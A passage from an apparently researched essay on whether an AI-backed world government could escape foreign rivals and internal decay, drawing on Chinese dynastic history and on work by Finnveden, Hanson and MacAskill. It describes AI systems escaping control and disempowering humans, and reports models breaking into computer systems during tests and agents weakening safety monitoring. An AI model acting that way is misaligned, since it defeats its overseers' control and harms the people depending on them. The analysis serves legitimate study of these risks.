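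Wang Mang's own government collapsed in 23, and a member of the Han family restored the dynasty two years later. The Han dynasty fell for good in 220. The Yellow Turban rebellion of 184 had led the court to give more power to regional commanders, who then fought each other for control of the country. One of them, Cao Cao, took charge of the last emperor, and Cao Cao's son later replaced the emperor. To explain the dynasty's fall, different historians emphasise landowners who kept peasants off the tax rolls, feuds between eunuchs and officials, or epidemics. There was also some foreign pressure, as expensive wars with the Qiang people in the north-west had weakened the treasury.

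The Tang dynasty (618–907) comes closer to a natural experiment. In 755 An Lushan, a general who commanded armies on the north-eastern frontier, rebelled and took the capital. The Tang recovered it with help from the Uyghurs, a nomadic people to the north, but many provincial governors stopped obeying the court. Tibet briefly captured the capital in 763. Both powerful neighbours later collapsed. Kyrgyz attackers destroyed the Uyghur empire in 840, and the Tibetan empire broke up soon afterwards.

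The Tang dynasty did not recover even after its strongest rivals were gone. Starting in the 870s, a rebel army under Huang Chao, a salt smuggler who had failed the civil service examinations, crossed much of the country and took the capital. Zhu Wen, one of Huang's commanders, defected to the Tang, gained control of the court and ended the dynasty in 907.

Some climate researchers have blamed drought for the Tang dynasty's fall, but weather records from its last decades also describe many wet summers. The historian Nicolas Tackett challenges the idea of a long social decline. Using tomb inscriptions, he found that the old aristocratic families held on to high office until Huang Chao's rebellion, when violence destroyed much of their power. The dynasty had also given frontier generals large armies to fight foreign enemies, and it couldn't easily take the armies back when those enemies disappeared.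 Nanzhao, a new power in the south-west, attacked during the 860s. The Tang case suggests that losing old rivals may not save a badly weakened regime, but it is less useful for judging a regime that never had to create such armies.

### Who removed China's emperors?

In Wang's data, foreigners rarely removed Chinese emperors. Of the 282 who ruled between 221 BC and 1911, 152 died naturally in power. Another nine abdicated voluntarily, died in accidents or poisoned themselves with elixirs. The table covers the other 121.

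| How the emperor lost power | Number | Share of the 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Elites murdered or removed him | 76 | 63% |
| Civil war | 32 | 26% |
| War with a foreign power | 7 | 6% |
| A son or concubine murdered him | 6 | 5% |

Wang concludes that elites within the regime were a greater danger than foreigners or the masses. The founder of the Tang, for instance, had been a governor under the previous dynasty. Officials and generals knew where the weapons, grain and tax records were, which gave them an advantage over peasant rebels.

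The numbers are less clear about popular revolts, because a civil war could involve peasants, officials or both. Wang defines the elite broadly enough to include the founder of the Han, who had been a local patrol officer. The founder of the Ming, Zhu Yuanzhang, came from a poor peasant family. Elites who removed an emperor often replaced him with one of his relatives, so the dynasty continued.

China was also divided for long periods, and a rival Chinese court could be as dangerous as a foreign state. A war between two such courts is not clearly civil or foreign. The data therefore show that emperors had more to fear from people nearby than from the steppe, but they do not show how safe emperors were in years without a serious external rival.

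Emperors who named a successor were 64% less likely to be deposed, although secure emperors may also have found it easier to name one. In VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, Wang reports that emperors at first became less secure over the centuries, as their chance of being overthrown by elites rose to almost 50%, and became extremely secure only later.

Wang argues in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* that rulers had to weaken elite networks to protect themselves from assassination, even though those networks had helped make the state strong. Qing emperors had some of the longest reigns in the world while their government collected very little tax. An emperor without strong foreign enemies has less need of a powerful state, so he can more easily accept a weaker one in exchange for his own safety. He may keep his throne for decades while his government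 becomes less able to handle a rebellion, a famine or a new rival.

### Why a peerless state might fall further

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter attributed collapse to the rising cost of solving problems. He argued that states respond to trouble by adding officials, rules, soldiers and public works. The most useful measures usually come first, so later ones bring less benefit for their cost, and eventually the state has little left in reserve. Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) quotes his view that "major, unexpected stress surges" will come sooner or later, and a state without reserves may not survive one.

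Rome was one of his main examples. Conquest brought in treasure only once, but the new provinces needed garrisons and governors for centuries. In 66 BC Cicero complained that only the province of Asia produced a surplus, although he was probably exaggerating. But this is partly an argument about foreign rivals, because much of the cost came from armies guarding the frontiers.

Tainter used "collapse" to mean a rapid loss of complexity, with less central control, trade and specialised work, rather than a change of rulers. He believed this could happen only in a power vacuum. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* explains that he contrasted the Western Roman Empire, which broke into small pieces, with the Byzantine and Ottoman empires, whose neighbours gradually took their land. A failing state with strong neighbours usually gets new rulers, who keep much of its administration running. When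 all the states in a region are competing and equally exhausted, as Tainter thought the Maya were, they collapse together.

In this theory, the absence of neighbours makes the consequences of failure worse but does not cause the failure. It could also make failure easier to avoid. Tainter thought that competing states could not cut back, because a state that did so would risk domination by a rival. A state with no rivals could reduce its army or give up costly territory without that risk.

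The anonymous reviewer on Astral Codex Ten asks why a state wouldn't stop growing at its best size. Tainter answers that new problems keep arising and need new solutions. The reviewer finds this answer weak and adds that some growth is hard to undo, because people come to expect the benefits they receive, and tax dodgers and tax collectors keep forcing each other to become more sophisticated.

Tainter also predicted that no individual country could collapse any more, because other complex states now filled the world. Somalia is a better counterexample than the Soviet Union, which the reviewer cites. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991 and no neighbour absorbed the country, whereas the 15 republics that replaced the Soviet Union kept functioning governments. In *Sudden Losses of Complexity*, published in the London Review of Books, the anthropologist Edmund Leach objected more broadly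 that Tainter stretched a single rule to fit every case. Almost any government under strain has rising costs, so the theory is difficult to prove wrong.

### Strong empires and new enemies

In 221 BC the state of Qin defeated its last Chinese rival, and its ruler became the First Emperor. He ordered officials to collect and melt down bronze weapons to show that nobody would need them again. According to *Ancient China and Its Enemies*, a Qin army of reportedly 300,000 was fighting the Xiongnu only a few years later. By the end of the century, the Xiongnu had united and become the most dangerous enemy of the new Han dynasty.

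The anthropologist Thomas Barfield argues that large steppe confederations grew up alongside strong Chinese dynasties because they depended on Chinese wealth. A nomad leader threatened to raid China, obtained payments or trade, and used the goods to keep other tribes loyal. A poor or divided China could not pay enough to hold a large confederation together. The Asian Review of Books' *Shadow Empires* reports that Barfield pairs the Xiongnu with the Han and the Göktürks with the Tang. Such rivals had good reason to preserve the dynasties that paid them, which helps explain why the Uyghurs rescued the Tang.

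Nicola Di Cosmo, the historian whose book Pines reviews, argues instead that the nomads organised to defend themselves after Qin armies invaded Xiongnu pastures in 215–214 BC. The Xiongnu had begun to unite by 209 BC, several years before the Han controlled China, which fits Di Cosmo's explanation better than Barfield's. Barfield's explanation also fits the Mongols poorly, because Genghis Khan united them in 1206, when several states shared what is now China.

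Barfield and Di Cosmo agree that a dominant empire can create its own rivals, either by being rich enough to extort or by attacking its neighbours. Besides defeating existing rivals, the empire therefore has to prevent new ones from forming, which Chinese dynasties found very hard. They could win battles on the steppe, but the nomads had no cities to capture, and farmers could not easily settle their land.

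The Qing came closest to ending the threat from the steppe. By the late 1750s they had destroyed the Zunghars, the last powerful steppe confederation, and Russia had taken control of much of the rest of the steppe. The Qing then had about eighty years without a strong rival, during which government revenue fell further behind population growth. Britain, the next dangerous enemy, came by sea with weapons the Qing could not match. The Tokugawa peace in Japan also ended when a better-armed foreign power arrived by sea.

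New rivals can also come from inside an empire, as An Lushan did, or from a province that breaks away. A regime is likely to avoid them for a very long time only if the annual risk is very low. If a new rival had a 0.5% chance of emerging each year, the chance of at least one within two centuries would be 63%. To have a 90% chance of facing none for a thousand years, a regime would need to keep the annual risk to about 0.01%.

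## Could an AI-backed world order be free of outside rivals?

Foreign powers helped bring down the Tokugawa, the Qing and the Ottomans, and even the strongest Chinese dynasties could not stop new enemies from forming on the steppe. A government that ruled the whole world would start with no foreign enemies. Some researchers think advanced AI would also let it prevent new ones for as long as it liked. They may be right about what such a government could do, even if nobody ever gains the control of the world needed to form one.

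### Dominant institutions and singletons

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that a world order could keep rivals away. They discuss a "dominant institution", an organisation with uncontested military and economic superiority. They assume it wants to keep this superiority and has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They also assume it can make all the AI systems it needs and that these systems reliably share its goals.

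The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older idea of a singleton is broader. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a world of separate communities that all enforced the same moral code. A singleton could therefore be flexible and contain a lot of variety.

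### How to keep rivals from forming

Finnveden and colleagues start from the reasons past governments did not last, one of which was foreign intervention. The Aztec Empire had lasted about a century when Spain and its local allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years when it lost a war. A world government would not face this threat because it would have no foreign rivals.

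That much is true by definition, since an institution with a serious rival would not be dominant. The more interesting claim is that it could stay dominant. The argument has four steps:

1. Loyal AI systems do everything the institution needs to survive, from running power stations to commanding the army. Nobody can then bring it down by going on strike or refusing orders.
2. The institution keeps copies of everything important in many places, so an attack has to succeed almost everywhere at once.
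3. An opponent therefore has to build something dangerous, such as a new weapon or an army, which takes many steps that somebody might notice.
4. The institution can make far more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal AI systems, so it has enough of them to watch everyone.

Finnveden and colleagues think an AI-backed world order would probably need to prevent only three things: weapons of mass destruction, a competing organisation of similar strength, and unauthorised journeys to parts of space it did not control. But they also consider the extreme case of one AI system watching each person. In 2022, renting chips with probably at least the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the value of everything the world produces in a year.

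They expect the price to fall. It has historically dropped by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the fastest rate, the bill would be about $2.3 trillion, or roughly 2% of present world output. At the slowest rate, it would still exceed present world output. Constant surveillance of everyone is therefore cheap only if computing prices fall quickly or AI makes the world much richer.

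Finnveden and colleagues list three things that could still end the institution's rule: an alien civilisation, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupted the whole universe. Contact with aliens is probably billions of years away, according to the models they cite. They are less certain about computer security, because one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

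### Possible is not the same as likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what AGI would make feasible. They argue that an AGI-backed institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the leading powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. They do not predict that the powers will agree, and they suggest that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change.

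Published estimates of likelihood are hard to compare because they concern different events. Bostrom thought that a singleton of some kind would more likely than not form eventually. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that the political scientist Alexander Wendt called a world government "inevitable". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from a careers charity, puts the chance of a very long-lasting totalitarian regime below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. None of these informed guesses is based on a record of similar events.

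### Nobody left to envy

Caplan points out that a world order would remove comparison with other countries as well as the threat of invasion. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. But to keep up with freer countries, they must "expose potential successors to demoralizing outside influences". A regime with no rivals could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind.

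The legal scholar Ilya Somin agrees, arguing in *Perils of World Government* (2008) that rival free societies have been the greatest threat to the survival of totalitarian regimes. In his account, they overthrew the regime in Nazi Germany and inspired the reforms that brought down those in the Soviet bloc. A global regime would have no outside rivals to overthrow it or inspire such reforms.

Caplan's best example is the Soviet Union. By the late 1980s, its people were poor by Western standards but lived far better than under Stalin. In Econlib's *The Idea Trap*, he argues that the Soviet empire could have lasted to this day, but its leadership "simply lost faith". On this account, comparison with outside rivals matters mainly for its effect on the elite. Caplan is more doubtful about its effect on ordinary people. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a government that forbids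 its citizens to meet foreigners because the truth might destroy their morale. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan suggests that such a ban would reflect the leaders' paranoia more than any serious danger to the regime.

Other communist governments survived the same comparison with richer neighbours. North Korea borders a much richer country whose people speak the same language, and the Kim family has ruled it for more than 75 years. Chinese leaders in the late 1970s could see that Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan had overtaken China. They reformed the economy and kept the Communist Party in power. Richer neighbours gave both Soviet and Chinese leaders a reason to reform, but reform ended the Soviet regime and probably strengthened the Chinese one.

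A world order would also lose the help that states now get from outside. Bostrom points out that when a state stagnates today, it can borrow technology from abroad or copy a foreign model of reform, and some of its people can emigrate. None of this would be possible in a bad singleton. Its subjects could still compare their lives with the past, or one province with another, unless the government controlled that information as well.

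### Who could gain that much power?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) how one project might come to rule the world without setting out to. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the AGI followed. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon have systems far beyond anyone else's. It could use them to automate most of the economy, raise a large army and stop others from building similar AI. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help.

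A private company is the least likely to succeed, according to the note, because its own government has much more force and could take it over. A single government would not have that problem, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts unless it shared the technology. A coalition of governments would have more force and fewer enemies, and it might control the whole chip supply chain. But its members could obstruct each other, which Forethought sees as a safeguard against dictatorship, though it makes a coalition less like a single ruler.

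A country might also gain dominance by growing much richer than everyone else, without attacking anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Extra output can then pay for more AI and robots, which produce still more output. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

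where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. In the invented example below, one country starts out twice as large as another, and their initial growth rates are 4% and 2% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
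| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 96% |

If both countries had grown at the same steady rate, the larger one's share would have stayed at 67%. The formula gives infinite output in year 25, so real growth would have to slow before then. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes dominance harder, because countries that trade freely grow together like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that much. He thinks the United States could reach about 70% alone if AI helped it as much as the Industrial Revolution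 helped Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. But Britain began with a percent or two and never came close to half, so this is a weak precedent.

A country might make its lead permanent by using resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that captured much of the rest would have a far larger economy than any other. Davidson thinks space could create dominance only if a modest lead on Earth were enough to take nearly everything there. Otherwise, it would help an already dominant country stay dominant.

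### Copying, close competitors and nuclear weapons

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can steal it, buy it and take it apart, or learn from published results. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training methods. Selling AI abroad also spreads technology. If American AI systems showed German workers how to build better robots in German factories, many of the robots would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of money, perhaps to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

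In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter replied that keeping secrets would become much easier once AI replaced human researchers, because no human employees would know them and no human spy could join the team. A small country with a long enough head start might then outgrow everyone, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good answer to espionage inside a laboratory, but customers abroad could still buy a robot and take it apart. The argument therefore works best for a country that keeps its best technology at home.

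At the end of 2026, no company or country has an uncontested lead in AI. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and their makers let anyone download them. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so public comparisons may understate the gap.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides advance at the same rate. If the useful output of their AI systems doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times as much as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much. The same lead could therefore be a minor commercial advantage today and a decisive military one later. It would matter less if progress slowed before the leader had turned better software into factories and weapons,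 because its rivals would have time to catch up.

Nuclear weapons are a different kind of obstacle, because a country can use them to deter a much richer and more advanced enemy. Nine countries have them, and several keep some on submarines, which are hard to find. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one before it fires. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a one in ten risk that at least one survives to destroy several cities.

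AI might improve those odds by finding submarines, intercepting missiles or disabling the computers that control them. Forethought's note lists disarming every other military without bloodshed among the things a superintelligent system might do. Until somebody can do that with great confidence, even a poor nuclear-armed state remains a rival. Deterrence is less useful against an opponent that just keeps growing, since few governments would start a nuclear war over their share of world output. But they might strike early if they expected to lose their independence. Forethought warns that countries outside a leading project might attack it or steal its models for that reason. It recommends giving them a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

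### Where new rivals could come from

Even after one institution gained control, part of it might break away. An Lushan in Tang China and Muhammad Ali in Ottoman Egypt became dangerous because they commanded soldiers who would follow them against their ruler. A governor could not lead a revolt with AI soldiers that obeyed only the central government. But a world order might well let each region control its own forces, especially if it began as a coalition whose members did not trust one another. Those members would keep much of what they needed to become rivals again.

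The rulers might also split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Seven rounds of this would leave only two people. If everyone can foresee this, most of them have a reason not to begin.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a winning bloc together, or that a government could prevent its own country from splitting. The case for ideology is not very strong, since the Soviet Union and China were both communist but quarrelled bitterly from the late 1950s and fought on their border in 1969. A government could be better at preventing a split if AI systems enforced its rules. Its leaders would first have to agree on the rules and then give up the power to change them for their own benefit.

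Settlement beyond Earth could create rivals outside the government's control. Bostrom says a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth. Radio messages take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a government could still supervise a settlement there. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a colony there would have to make its own decisions. Finnveden and colleagues propose sending AI systems with the same fixed goals on every expedition, along with agreed procedures for settling later disagreements. The government would also have to keep everyone else from leaving until it controlled all the places they could go. This seems achievable near Earth, where a large rocket launch is very hard to hide, but the AI systems would have to keep their original goals for a very long time.

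An AI system with its own goals could also become a rival if it escaped to computers outside the government's control and gained weapons or factories there. Loyal AI systems might fail to recognise the danger if the escaped system were much more capable than they were. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think a dominant institution might have to keep the most advanced AI for itself, possibly by banning anything better. If nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal, they expect that humans could permanently lose power to those systems. One or more of these systems might then become the dominant institution.

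### A few blocs instead of one ruler

Close competition and nuclear deterrence make a world of two or three AI-backed blocs at least as plausible as a world with one ruler. Each bloc might use AI to suppress opposition at home and still face rivals that could invade it, copy its technology or draw away its allies. A bloc that banned new technology to protect its rulers would risk defeat by one that did not. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the foreign threat would still make some rulers accept changes they would otherwise block.

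A regime could still face military rivals even if it no longer had to fear comparison with a better society. The three blocs in Orwell's novel are all oppressive and constantly at war. Their leaders might study each other's weapons closely without finding a freer or happier society to admire. Caplan's argument applies only if at least one bloc is visibly better to live in.

The blocs might also agree to stop competing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with different aims could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. If the blocs trusted the design and could no longer overturn it, they would have formed a singleton in Bostrom's sense without any of them defeating the others.

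## Would an AI-backed world order still decay from within?

A world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it, but it could still run short of money, fill up with quarrelling officials or provoke a revolt. Problems like these were weakening the Qing long before Britain attacked. Some researchers think AI could prevent such problems. Others think a world government might slowly stop working, with nobody outside able to replace it.

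### Three prices of rigidity

If a regime cannot change, its rulers may lose power, its economy and laws may stop improving, or it may fail to cope with a new shock, such as an epidemic. When the regime has strong neighbours, one of these problems tends to lead to another. The Qing, for example, fell behind Japan, lost a war to it in 1895 and lost the throne 17 years later.

Without rivals, stagnation would be much less dangerous to the rulers. They could stay in power for centuries while their subjects went without the better medicine, higher wages or fairer laws that a more flexible government would have allowed. The long-reigning Qing emperors, whose government was weak, are a partial example.

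Shocks would be harder for rulers to escape, because a new disease or a worldwide computer failure could hurt everyone. A government that had solved no new problems for generations might respond badly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a government could lose the ability to handle such problems without anyone deciding to give it up. Officials keep moving resources to whichever problem is most visible, so the agencies that prevent future disasters weaken without explicit cuts. Within decades, institutions can no longer plan far ahead, and rebuilding that ability becomes too expensive.

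Subjects would also lose the option of leaving, a traditional escape from bad government. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Somin warns that under an oppressive world government "there will be nowhere else to go". He thinks moving to a better-run place, which he calls "foot voting", is in some ways better than ordinary voting. People have good reason to choose carefully where to move because the choice changes their own lives, while one vote almost never changes an election. Emigration can also push governments to improve, because states compete for workers and investment. East Germany lost so many people to the West that it built a wall in 1961 to keep the rest in.

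Somin concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between regions. People could then choose among provinces, provided the provinces were free to differ. He doubts they would stay free to differ, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time.

He also warns that a democratic world government could become a dictatorship. Assuming a 1% risk each year, he puts the chance of this within a century at 37%, but that is the chance that democracy survives. The chance of dictatorship would be 63%, which strengthens his argument.

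### Hanson's case for rot

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suspects that a world government would decay even if nobody could attack it. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he builds the case from several kinds of system:

1. Software: programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new machines. Parts that were once separate come to depend on each other, so each change costs more and the program changes less. Tidying the code helps for a while, but owners eventually scrap almost every large program and start again.
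2. Law: legal systems also grow more tangled and harder to change, although a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law in the sixth century.
3. Firms: older firms tend to grow more slowly than young ones.
4. Industries: an industry with many different firms keeps innovating, but innovation slows when a few firms dominate it. Strict rules coordinated across the world can have the same effect, as Hanson thinks happened with nuclear power.
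5. Empires: they have repeatedly risen and fallen, which suggests to Hanson that they rot too.

Life on Earth has kept accumulating innovations even though every organism dies, because competitors replace whatever decays. Similarly, new programs replace old ones, and stronger states replace failing empires. A world government would have no competitor to replace it.

Hanson presents internal decay as a risk to investigate, not a prediction. He does not know exactly what separates systems that renew themselves from systems that decay, and he asks whether keeping global institutions simple, with few connections between their parts, would be enough to prevent it.

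His evidence about firms suggests stagnation more than collapse. He reports that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, and Ciliberti found the same for empires. A world government that aged like a firm would improve more and more slowly but be no more likely to fall. Even a firm's slower growth may not be decay, since a firm that already serves most of its possible customers has less room to grow.

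Hanson later added Scheffer and colleagues' study of ageing states, which fits his argument better but does not distinguish decay from conquest.

The comparison with software is the best explanation of how decay might happen, but it also suggests two remedies. Programs become tangled partly because the machines they run on and the customers they serve keep changing, so a government that prevented most change would have less to adapt to. It could also replace its agencies one at a time, as a company writes a new program while the old one is still running. AI is already making software rewrites much cheaper.

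Justinian's reform shows that a ruler can sometimes simplify a tangled legal system without a change of regime. France got a simplified code, under Napoleon, only after a revolution had removed many of the people who benefited from the old laws. A world government might have the technical means to renew itself but lack rulers willing to upset their own supporters.

### Drifting culture

Hanson's more recent writing is about culture. *Our Big Oops* focuses on norms that people find hard to change alone, such as how many children to have. Three centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours replaced them.

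He thinks this process has broken down. Educated people around the world now share much of the same culture, and whole cultures rarely die out. The economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change old norms. Harmful norms can therefore spread widely and last a long time. In *What If Culture Is Unstable?*, he uses this to explain why civilisations rise and fall. Large, rich societies face weak pressure to keep norms that work, so they gradually adopt worse ones.

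A world government with one official culture would be an extreme case of this. But Hanson's evidence for the theory is uneven. Falling birth rates in most of the world fit it, but he also lists rising mental illness and excessive regulation, which are harder to measure and have many possible causes. He acknowledges that technology and business methods are improving at record rates, because people can easily try new ones on their own.

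Hanson expects a temporary decline. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* quotes him predicting several centuries of decline and lost liberty, but adding that "it's not existential". He thinks religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would eventually take over. A group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would number 13 billion after three centuries, so the forecast depends heavily on nothing changing in the meantime. A world government could also stop such a group from replacing it.

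AI would make falling birth rates less dangerous to the rulers, because they would not need human workers or soldiers. The population could shrink for centuries while the government kept working. Hanson thinks human-level AI would restore competition between cultures only if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures. A world government that depended on obedient AI would have a strong reason to forbid that.

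### A government that works too well

Hanson also has the opposite worry, that a world government might be good at pursuing bad goals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits he had overlooked this. He had assumed that a world government using existing methods would be so incompetent that it probably wouldn't last long. But he had also invented futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, it could make a world government practical.

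If such a government aimed to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy, Hanson thinks it might block every rival "while allowing cultural drift to shrink us comfortably toward extinction". The government itself would not decay, but its rigidity would still harm its subjects.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that better government would widen the gap between places with good goals and places with bad ones. With many governments, people could see which goals turned out well and copy them, but under a single government everyone would depend on its choice of goals.

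### AI staff in place of disloyal humans

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how an AI-backed regime could avoid internal collapse. It divides rebellions into two kinds. In the first, people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, join the rebels or let them win. In the second, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal. The Qing dynasty's last crisis was of the first kind, since it began with a mutiny in its own army. Loyal AI staff would prevent the first kind of rebellion, and overwhelming force would prevent the second.

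AI would also solve the problem of succession, because AI systems need not age or die, but this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that if dictators did not age, the average one would rule only about four years longer. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that cities, nations and clubs often change their values even though they do not die of old age, and that software rots despite being immortal.

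Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping values from changing by storing them in AI minds. When a problem arises that a constitution's drafters never imagined, readers must guess how they would have judged it, but a stored mind could consider the problem and give an answer. The institution would protect these minds with digital error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping several copies and trusting the majority.

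Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption each year, independently of the others, and the institution repairs damaged copies every year. The risk that most of the copies fail together drops quickly:

| Copies | Chance each year that most are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

Extra copies protect only against independent errors. If the copies share a design flaw that has a 0.01% chance of corrupting all of them each year, more copies cannot reduce that risk. The chance of avoiding such corruption would be about 90% over a thousand years, but only about 1 in 20,000 over a hundred thousand years.

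Error correction also cannot stop an AI system from changing its goals as it learns. An AI system that runs a power grid or negotiates with people has to learn new things, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, some of those lessons might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Return each system to a thoroughly tested earlier state as often as its work allows.
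- Have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
- Test systems in simulated crises, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.
- For an important decision, wake several copies of the original system, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers.

If some argument kept changing the AI systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. It could also stop philosophical research, or even halt all technological and social change, so that nothing new would ever happen and its old instructions would remain adequate.

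This last option makes the disagreement with Hanson smaller than it first appears. He fears that a world government would stagnate, while Finnveden and colleagues treat stagnation as a safety measure that a determined institution could choose. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. Neither side shows that a government could both last that long and keep improving.

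### How reliable is the loyal AI premise?

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that an institution could preserve information and, once dominant, protect itself. They are less certain that people can build AI systems with the right goals and keep those goals stable. They know of no convincing reason this would be impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

They also point out that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's AI companies. It would need only human-level systems and could ban competing ones, so it could use safety checks that a company racing its rivals would find too slow or expensive.

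AI systems' record so far is not reassuring. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. In October METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards. A world government would depend on much more capable systems, so that reason would no longer apply.

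### Can short-term control become permanent?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world power that trains an AI system to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the army and police. The world power occasionally reloads the original version of the AI to check that later versions have not strayed from it. This would be like still being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

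In his darker example, Stalin could have filled the Soviet leadership, army and police with copies of his own mind, had he been able to make them. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of one person could come into conflict, because each might pursue his own happiness. A purpose-built AI system would probably be a safer choice for a dictator than copies of himself.

A regime would not need a perfect system from the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who were secure for 10 years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

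Whether the regime lasts depends on how quickly its risk of collapse declines. Suppose it has a 10% chance of collapsing during each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. It would pass a million years in the 17th stage, but its chance of surviving that long would be 17%. If the risk per stage also halved each time, starting at 10%, its chance of never collapsing would be about 81%. The leaders would therefore have to keep getting better at staying in power. But if Hanson is right that old systems become harder to change, each improvement would be harder than the last.

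MacAskill also thinks a future dictator might not need to watch his subjects, because he could design new people and AI systems to support him. That would prevent revolts, but a population that could only approve would also give its rulers no warning when something was wrong. The Qing court got such warnings from tax riots and petitions, even if it often ignored them.

MacAskill thinks that without outside competition, institutions would last longer because they would face less pressure to change, while Hanson thinks they would work less well for the same reason. Both could be right. MacAskill is mainly concerned with whether values last, which he says matters much more than whether a particular regime does.

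He estimates, as a personal judgement, that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely possible futures differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century. Most of the variance would remain. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), he argued against settling the future now, because locking in today's best guesses could preserve mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

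### Could AI innovate without competition?

Even a lasting world government might avoid stagnation if AI supplied new ideas. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler nobody can remove allows useful inventions. A secure world government could therefore put millions of AI researchers to work on medicine, energy and farming.

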